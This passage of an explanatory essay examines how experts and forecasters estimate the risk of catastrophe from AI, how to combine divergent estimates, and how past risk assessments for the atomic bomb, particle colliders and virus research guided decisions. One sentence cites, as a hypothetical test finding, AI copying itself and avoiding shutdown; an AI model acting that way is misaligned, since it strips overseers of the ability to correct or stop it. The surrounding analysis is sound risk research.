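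*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The other eleven were worried specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks they read, argued and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end they could summarise each other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

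They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously, and the worried group would worry somewhat less if years passed without one. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

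Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. Someone who expects the danger to come mostly after 2100 has good reason to oppose a halt now, but can't dismiss the fear as foolish.

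One reader of the report argued that the sceptics' refusal to change their views was a very strong sign that the arguments for danger weren't good enough. The superforecasters had proven records and little to lose by changing their minds. That is reasonable, but they also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. This assumption would have served them well on most past questions but would mislead them badly if AI were an exception.

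### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
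| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, but the specialists were further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse on average than if they had simply predicted that nothing would change.

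The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate forecasters were and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. So neither Nora nor a sceptic can claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

She can still point out that the superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI, which matters if slow progress was one of their reasons for expecting little danger. They have since changed their minds about speed. *Introducing LEAP* describes the three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the institute now runs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the panel's answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86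 to 8.06. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate is 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

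Nora could quote that 10%, but she would have to add that it assumes rapid progress. Someone who thought the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely would arrive at about 6%. The 10% is also an estimate for the loss of a tenth of humanity, not for extinction. A 10% chance of that loss means 80 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million for a 10% chance of losing everyone.

Other experts gave much higher figures for a looser definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. The survey defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Assuming nobody took extra precautions, the experts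 put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for each of 18 kinds of risk. For AI with dangerous capabilities, they put it at 21.5%.

These numbers are hard to believe together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap a good deal, so the experts presumably expected a lower chance than that. But the institute's panel gave only a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI disaster would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a 25% chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would happen by 2031. That implies about a 16% chance of any disaster of this size by 2031, which is less than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues caution that their averages summarise what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

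Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the first question from the 2023 survey to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. People repeat each other too, so Nora shouldn't count every repetition of 10% as new evidence.

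### No reference class, no theory, no score

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these estimates. They agree that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can justify such a figure in any of the ways that normally persuade a sceptic.

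The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Extinction from AI has no good reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers can work out from thousands of small impacts how often a large one should occur, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

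The remaining way to judge an estimate is by the forecaster's own record, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to superintelligence, and that scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

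This is a strong argument against trusting someone who says 1% when the truth might be 1 in a million, but it is weaker against an estimate of 10%. If a forecaster gave 10% to each of 50 unrelated events and none of them happened, we would have good reason to think the figure too high, because the chance of that result would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, if the figure were right. We can't test a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe this way, because nobody can find 50 events like the arrival of superintelligence.

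Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published estimates to be too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and because in some circles a high estimate shows commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for debate, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk. Researchers whose careers depend on AI also have a motive to play down the danger.

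### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should also want policies that help if it turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but that is itself a forecast about an event with no reference class.

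Governments also can't avoid the question by declining to estimate the risk. Suppose a limit on training runs would remove the risk of extinction but delay medicines that would have saved 10 million people. With 8 billion people alive, the limit would be expected to save more lives than the delay would lose if the risk were above 0.125% (10 million ÷ 8 billion). A government that rejects the limit in order to save lives is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not it has an estimate. Assuming that an unknown risk must be small is Alexander's "safe uncertainty fallacy".

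Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the government is following a principle about liberty and isn't trying to minimise deaths. That is a coherent reason to reject the limit, but citizens would still want to know how much danger they were accepting for the sake of the principle.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus in reply to the essay, argues that explicit probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can see who keeps getting AI progress right. This is true of progress, but the tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on catastrophe. A better argument for stating a number is that it reveals disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would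 want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word.

Another reader objected that estimates, low ones as much as high ones, may already account for the likelihood of the policy they are supposed to inform. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if governments do nothing and 0.5% if they restrict AI, and a forecaster is 95% sure that they will restrict it. Her estimate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1%. A minister who took that 1% as a reason not to restrict AI would raise the risk to 10%.

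Some forecasters in the surveys may well have given low estimates because they expected society to restrict dangerous AI. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups differed partly over how well society would respond to dangerous AI, and some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one could happen. Anyone using a low estimate to argue against a halt should first ask whether the forecaster was expecting one. Forecasters could avoid the problem by giving separate estimates with and without restrictions.

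### Combining 20% and 0.2%

Suppose half the experts put the risk at 20% and the other half at 0.2%, roughly the gap between the worried specialists and the sceptics in 2023. The arithmetic mean of the two figures is 10.1%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 2%. The same opinions can therefore support Nora's estimate or one about a fifth as large.

Each method suits a different kind of disagreement. Suppose a mushroom is equally likely to be either of two species, one that kills 20% of the people who eat it and one that kills 0.2%. If you eat it, your chance of dying is the arithmetic mean, 10.1%. Taking the arithmetic mean of expert estimates makes sense in the same way if one group of experts is right and you have no idea which.

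If two engineers use rough methods to estimate the chance that a valve will fail, and one says 20% and the other says 0.2%, the true figure may well lie between them. The geometric mean of their estimates is 2%, which is ten times lower than one and ten times higher than the other, so if 2% were correct, both engineers would have been wrong by the same factor. Taking the geometric mean of two groups' estimates makes sense if both groups are trying to measure the same thing and their errors tend to multiply the true answer by some factor.

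Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argues that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. On this view, we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But a person who eats the mushroom without knowing its species faces a 10.1% risk, even though there is an even chance that it is the safer one. In a comment on *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates defended a form of the geometric mean as a sensible default but accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for the simple mean.

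Extreme answers can distort both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.2% to 0.0002%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 2% to 0.06%. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some researchers in the 2023 survey did answer zero. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high answers. If the worried half said 40% instead of 20%, the arithmetic mean would double to about 20%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 2.8%.

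Many forecasters use the median to avoid this. In the 2022 tournament, using the median forecast made the short-term predictions considerably more accurate. But when experts split evenly into two camps, the median depends on who takes part. One extra worried expert would make it 20%, and one extra sceptic would make it 0.2%.

For superintelligence, the arithmetic mean seems easier to defend. The sceptics and the worried specialists had different views of how the world changes, which is more like not knowing the species of mushroom than making errors with the same valve. Nora needn't weight the two views equally. If she thought the sceptics were three times as likely to be right, her estimate would be 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.2%, or about 5%.

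### Which policies depend on the answer?

A doctoral researcher quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests first working out at what probability of doom people would choose differently. People care about this probability because the higher it is, the more they are willing to give up to reduce it.

Many policies would be the same whether the risk of catastrophe was 10% or 2%. Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside testing cost little compared with either risk. In Jones's model, heavy spending on safety research is justified even at 1%, provided that the research works. Both risks would also exceed a limit like HSE's, which is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public in Britain. Spread evenly over 75 years, a 10% risk is 1 in 750 a year and a 2% risk is 1 in 3,750.

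The case for a halt depends more on the risk estimate. If AI would only make people richer, a 10% risk is above Jones's cut-off of 4.9% for fairly cautious people, and a 2% risk is below it. A halt would also be harder to maintain at 2%. In the version of Grace's game where extinction counts as −100, a government that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat at 10%. At 2%, building alone is worth 9 − 2.2 = 6.8, so the government would be tempted to cheat, and the treaty would need much stricter inspections.

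The case for military enforcement depends even more on the estimate. Suppose that attacking secret data centres would halve the risk of extinction but carry a 4% chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. The expected death toll from war would be 2% of the world's population. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the attacks would save 5% of the population in expectation, but if it were 2%, they would save only 1% and so do more harm than good.

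If the sceptics' 0.2% were correct, Nora would probably no longer support a halt. Spread over 75 years, that risk is about 1 in 37,500 a year, which falls in the middle one of HSE's three risk regions. A British factory with that level of risk could stay open if its owners kept adding reasonable safeguards.

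## How have probability estimates guided past decisions?

Nora's support for a halt depends on whether the risk is nearer 10% or 0.2%. Other scientists have had to ask how likely their own work was to cause a catastrophe. They did so before testing the first atomic bomb, before switching on two particle colliders, and during a dispute over making viruses more transmissible.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

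In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might destroy all life on Earth. The bomb would work by splitting heavy atoms, and Teller feared that its heat would make light atoms in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

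Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". In an interview printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Bethe recalls that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test. They considered nitrogen the main danger because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the question was whether fusion would heat the air faster than the air lost energy. Much of the energy from fusion passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so that energy escapes instead of heating more air. If the losses exceed the gains, the reaction dies out.

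Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released as much energy as possible. Even under these assumptions, the air would lose more energy than it gained from fusion at every temperature. Where the margin was smallest, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Horgan quotes, says the margin becomes that narrow only at many tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit, far above the tens of millions at the centre of the Sun. A bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to that temperature.

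The argument's main weakness was that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists also mentioned a remote possibility that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. They found that nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. Some of the scientists did not know why the government wanted the data.

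In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked another group to redo the analysis, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at Livermore worked out what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would have to be far larger than anyone could imagine building.

### Compton's three in a million

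In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday magazine. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt this story, in which Compton fixed a limit in advance and then checked an estimate against it. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) points out that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe, nor any result that could be used to calculate one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

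Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on the interview because many of Compton's quotations in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Accounts also differ on the figure, which Horgan gives as one in three million.

On the other hand, Kent knows of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, and Compton would surely have wanted to if it had wrongly accused him of gambling with humanity's future. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the detailed calculations, which may be why he was still thinking about odds. So Compton may well have named a limit, but it is very unlikely that anyone calculated a probability to compare with it.

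The physicists who knew about the ignition problem went ahead because the energy argument persuaded them. Bethe later said that ignition was impossible, "not a matter of probabilities."

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) praises the Manhattan Project scientists for taking the danger seriously but criticises the way they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the people doing the checking badly wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord suggests that the project could have appointed a red team to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group to analyse the problem from scratch.

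Ord also cites a later miscalculation, of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. Scientists at Los Alamos expected the bomb to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT, but it released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute nothing. They had worked on that calculation for much longer than on the one about the atmosphere. Ord therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in the atmospheric calculation was below 1%.

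The comparison is slightly unfair to the earlier work. The designers of Castle Bravo tried to predict the size of an explosion and left out a reaction that mattered. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller tried to overstate the danger, so a mistake of the same size might not have reversed their conclusion. But Ord is right that nobody outside the project had a chance to look for mistakes.

### What the Moon shows about colliders

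In 1999 newspapers asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared the collisions would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. Certain kinds of strangelet could absorb nearby nuclei and keep growing until they consumed the planet.

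*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson on what would have to go wrong. Strangelets would have to exist, form reasonably stable lumps and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Glashow and Wilson thought it conceivable that strangelets exist, but exceedingly unlikely that the collider could make them.

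Physicists also had an argument that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of those collisions are at least as violent as the ones in a collider. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably no longer exist.

This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray makes on the Moon will move very fast and might pass straight through. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave debris almost at rest, which has more time to react with the matter around it. A group of physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down and eventually end up inside new stars. They would destroy the stars, and astronomers would see more stellar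 explosions than they do.

The CERN group and a group advising Brookhaven used these arguments to calculate the highest risk consistent with what astronomers observe. Kent multiplied the results by the world's population, then 6 billion.

| Calculation | Highest chance of catastrophe in ten years | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven group, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
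| CERN group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven group, middle assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven group put an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth in its most cautious case, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But its limit was 1 in 500 million per year, and a risk that high would give a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of destroying the Earth in that time.

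Kent proposes asking whether people would go ahead if the risk were as high as the limit allows. He thinks the American government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, so the CERN group's result isn't reassuring enough on its own. The leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

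Kent stresses that the figures in the table, including the 120 deaths, are upper limits rather than forecasts, that the theoretical case against killer strangelets is generally considered convincing, and that the true risk may be exactly zero. He complains that officials and commentators told the public that the astronomical evidence was enough by itself. After he objected, the Brookhaven group removed its reassuring descriptions and said it was relying on the theoretical arguments. However, Kent says the government had approved the experiments partly based on the first version, and as far as he knows, Brookhaven never asked for approval again.

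The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Brookhaven group's limits correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would, on average, have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. To reach the 95% confidence that scientists often ask for, the limits would have to be three times as high, since e⁻³ is about 5%. This would raise the limit of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 33,000.

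### How small is small enough?

Kent found that nobody had seriously examined how unlikely a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. He suggested starting from a British rule on nuclear waste, which requires operators to keep reducing a risk until it is below 1 in a million a year. An accident covered by the rule might kill about five people. The world's population was about a billion times larger, so Kent divided the limit by a billion to get 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

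He then tries counting future generations. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. The limit would fall to 1 in 10²² a year.

No one could ever show that an experiment met these limits, and Price's rule has the same problem when scaled up to extinction. The limits also leave out the benefits of the research. Kent accepts that a very small chance of a discovery that saves many lives might offset a very small chance of catastrophe.

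Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser standard called the asteroid test. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction, which is perhaps 1 in a billion a year. Kent finds this unconvincing, because an unavoidable danger doesn't normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

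The asteroid test is about a million times looser than Kent's first limit. The CERN group's main result fails both, though it only narrowly misses the asteroid test, so a scientist who already knew the result could easily pick a standard to suit it. Kent therefore wants governments to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a particular experiment.

### Three arguments about black holes

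By 2008 most of the worry had shifted to the possibility that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would create a tiny black hole. Frank Wilczek, one of Brookhaven's advisers, had given theoretical reasons why no collider of the time could make one. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote a new analysis of the danger. They made three arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails.

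1. Several different physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If black holes didn't evaporate, cosmic rays would have been making them on Earth for billions of years. Those with an electric charge would have slowed down and stayed here, and the Earth has survived. The LHC could be more dangerous than cosmic rays only if black holes quickly lost their charge, and physicists don't expect black holes that fail to evaporate to do that.
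3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or consume it quickly. In the second case, black holes made by cosmic rays would also quickly destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Astronomers can see that such stars survive for a very long time.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk and gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That figure would make the expected death toll negligible, but it leaves out the chance that a physicist has made a mistake, which is much greater than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

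### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Readers want to know the chance overall, which is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

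Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall risk. The possibility that the argument is sound but catastrophe happens anyway adds about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

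Estimating a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The CERN group's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%.

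Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) after the collider had been running for five years. The safety case had overlooked that only people on surviving planets can look back at the record. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below 1 in 10¹² a year.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of catastrophe would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the collider would meet this limit only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good basis for such confidence and asked for further analysis by a group that included people from outside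 physics.

The 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument may be too pessimistic. A flaw in an argument for safety leaves people roughly where they were before anyone made the argument, and even then most physicists would have thought a killer strangelet very unlikely, because so many separate things would have to go wrong. If the chance is one in a million instead, the total in the earlier example is only about two in a billion. The flaw at RHIC turned out to be harmless, since the corrected limit was lower than the original.

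A very low estimate is no more trustworthy than the argument behind it. The best remedy is to add independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

The formula, which allows for the chance that an argument is flawed, makes little difference to high estimates. Ord and colleagues note that it might change a 10% risk to 10.001%. Nora can therefore mostly ignore it, but someone who claims to have shown that superintelligence carries a one in a billion risk needs to use it.

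### Viruses and laboratory accidents

The probability of a laboratory leak should be easier to estimate than the probability that a collider will produce a dangerous strangelet, because laboratory workers sometimes catch the diseases they study. Yet experts disagreed far more about the risk of making viruses more transmissible than physicists did about the risk from colliders.

The dispute began with two papers on H5N1 bird flu that described viruses able to spread more easily between mammals. In January 2012 the main authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days, while defending its safety and importance. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the scientists themselves decided to extend the pause and then to end it after a year, saying that some countries had by then met the conditions for resuming.

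In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that even a moderately sized programme of such research would put many lives at risk. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for experiments on people, which permits a dangerous experiment only if its benefits outweigh the risks and could not be obtained more safely. As *Gain-of-Function Research* explains, Lipsitch and his co-authors would therefore count benefits such as better preparation for a pandemic only where they go beyond those of safer research.

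Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, used past infections at American high-security laboratories to estimate the risk. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had led one of the disputed experiments, calculated a far lower risk by accounting for the extra safeguards at his own laboratory.

Some invented numbers show how those two starting points can produce very different answers. Suppose someone at a typical laboratory catches the virus once in 100 years, and 1 in 20 such infections starts a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic is then 1 in 2,000 for each year a laboratory does the work. If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected toll is 5,000 deaths per laboratory per year.

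Suppose a more careful laboratory does the same experiments but has better equipment, vaccinates its staff and isolates anyone who might have been exposed. If each of these measures cuts the risk to a tenth, the chance of a pandemic falls to 1 in 2 million a year and the expected toll to five deaths.

Average laboratories are a poor guide to an unusually careful one, as critics of the higher estimate can fairly object, but a laboratory's own safety record can't establish a very low risk either. Twenty years without an infection would show only that the yearly chance of one was below about 14%, with 95% confidence. Any claim of a lower risk has to rest on an argument about how well the safeguards work and whether they fail independently. A careless worker, for example, might both skip a vaccination and fail to report an accident. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that the safeguards achieved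 nothing, the careful laboratory's risk would be about 1 in 180,000 a year, 11 times the original figure.

### From a funding pause to new rules

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make SARS, MERS and similar viruses more dangerous. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to recommend a policy, and it paid for a formal risk assessment. The assessors mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. This avoided some of the dispute about how often laboratories have accidents, but it couldn't show whether the total risk was acceptable.

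The board advised the government to resume funding once it had a system for managing the risks, and the government resumed it in December 2017. The new rules, quoted in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, applied to work that strengthened a pathogen "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. Officials would review each proposal, but the rules set no maximum probability of a pandemic. Experts disagreed about the risk both when the government stopped the work and when it let the work resume.

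The new system relied heavily on reviewers' judgement, so it mattered who could check them. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for the government to publish its reviews before experiments began, require approval from senior officials, and work towards common international rules.

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. In May 2025, just before it took effect, the president issued an executive order suspending federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and directing officials to write stricter rules.

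### Who checked, and against what limit

| Case | Who judged the risk | Outside scrutiny | Limit fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | Physicists on the bomb project | None | Possibly Compton's, but nobody calculated a risk to compare with it |
| RHIC | Physicists advising Brookhaven and CERN | Kent and others, who found errors in the published reassurances | None |
| LHC | Particle physicists | Ord and colleagues, who asked for more analysis | None |
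| Virus research | Scientists on both sides, then paid assessors | A federal advisory board | None |

An estimated probability didn't clearly settle any of these decisions. The atomic scientists relied on a physical argument, and so did the collider physicists in the end. The figures the collider physicists published were mostly useful for reassuring people. If someone had set a limit on the acceptable probability beforehand, the outcome might have been the same, but the physicists would have had to show that their figures met the limit, and critics would have known what to check.

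Kent also wants people with no stake in an experiment to help judge it. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he argues that ordinary scientific practice isn't careful enough when a mistake could end the world, and that someone should be assigned to play devil's advocate. This would have caused the collider projects little trouble beyond some delay. It would have been harder at Los Alamos, where secrecy kept most qualified critics out.

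Superintelligence resembles the virus dispute more than the other cases, because nobody has a theory of it as reliable as the physics of hot air. Without such a theory, a risk limit fixed in advance is less useful. If regulators allowed each laboratory at most a one in a million chance of causing a pandemic per year, they would have to close the first of the two imagined laboratories but could let the second continue. The first laboratory's owners would have a strong incentive to claim that their safeguards were as good as the second's, and the regulators would need a way to check.

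## What has holding back a single technology achieved and cost?

Nora wants to stop one branch of AI and leave the rest of computing alone. Biologists have tried something similar twice, with genetic engineering in the 1970s and with mirror bacteria since 2024. Governments have also shut down nuclear power stations while keeping other sources of electricity running, and economists have estimated how many deaths this caused in Japan.

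### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Soon after the technique appeared in 1973, some biologists worried that bacteria with dangerous new genes might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked researchers worldwide to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

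In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if containment matched the estimated hazard, a principle that Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed a more secure laboratory and bacteria too feeble to survive outside it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules based on the same principle.

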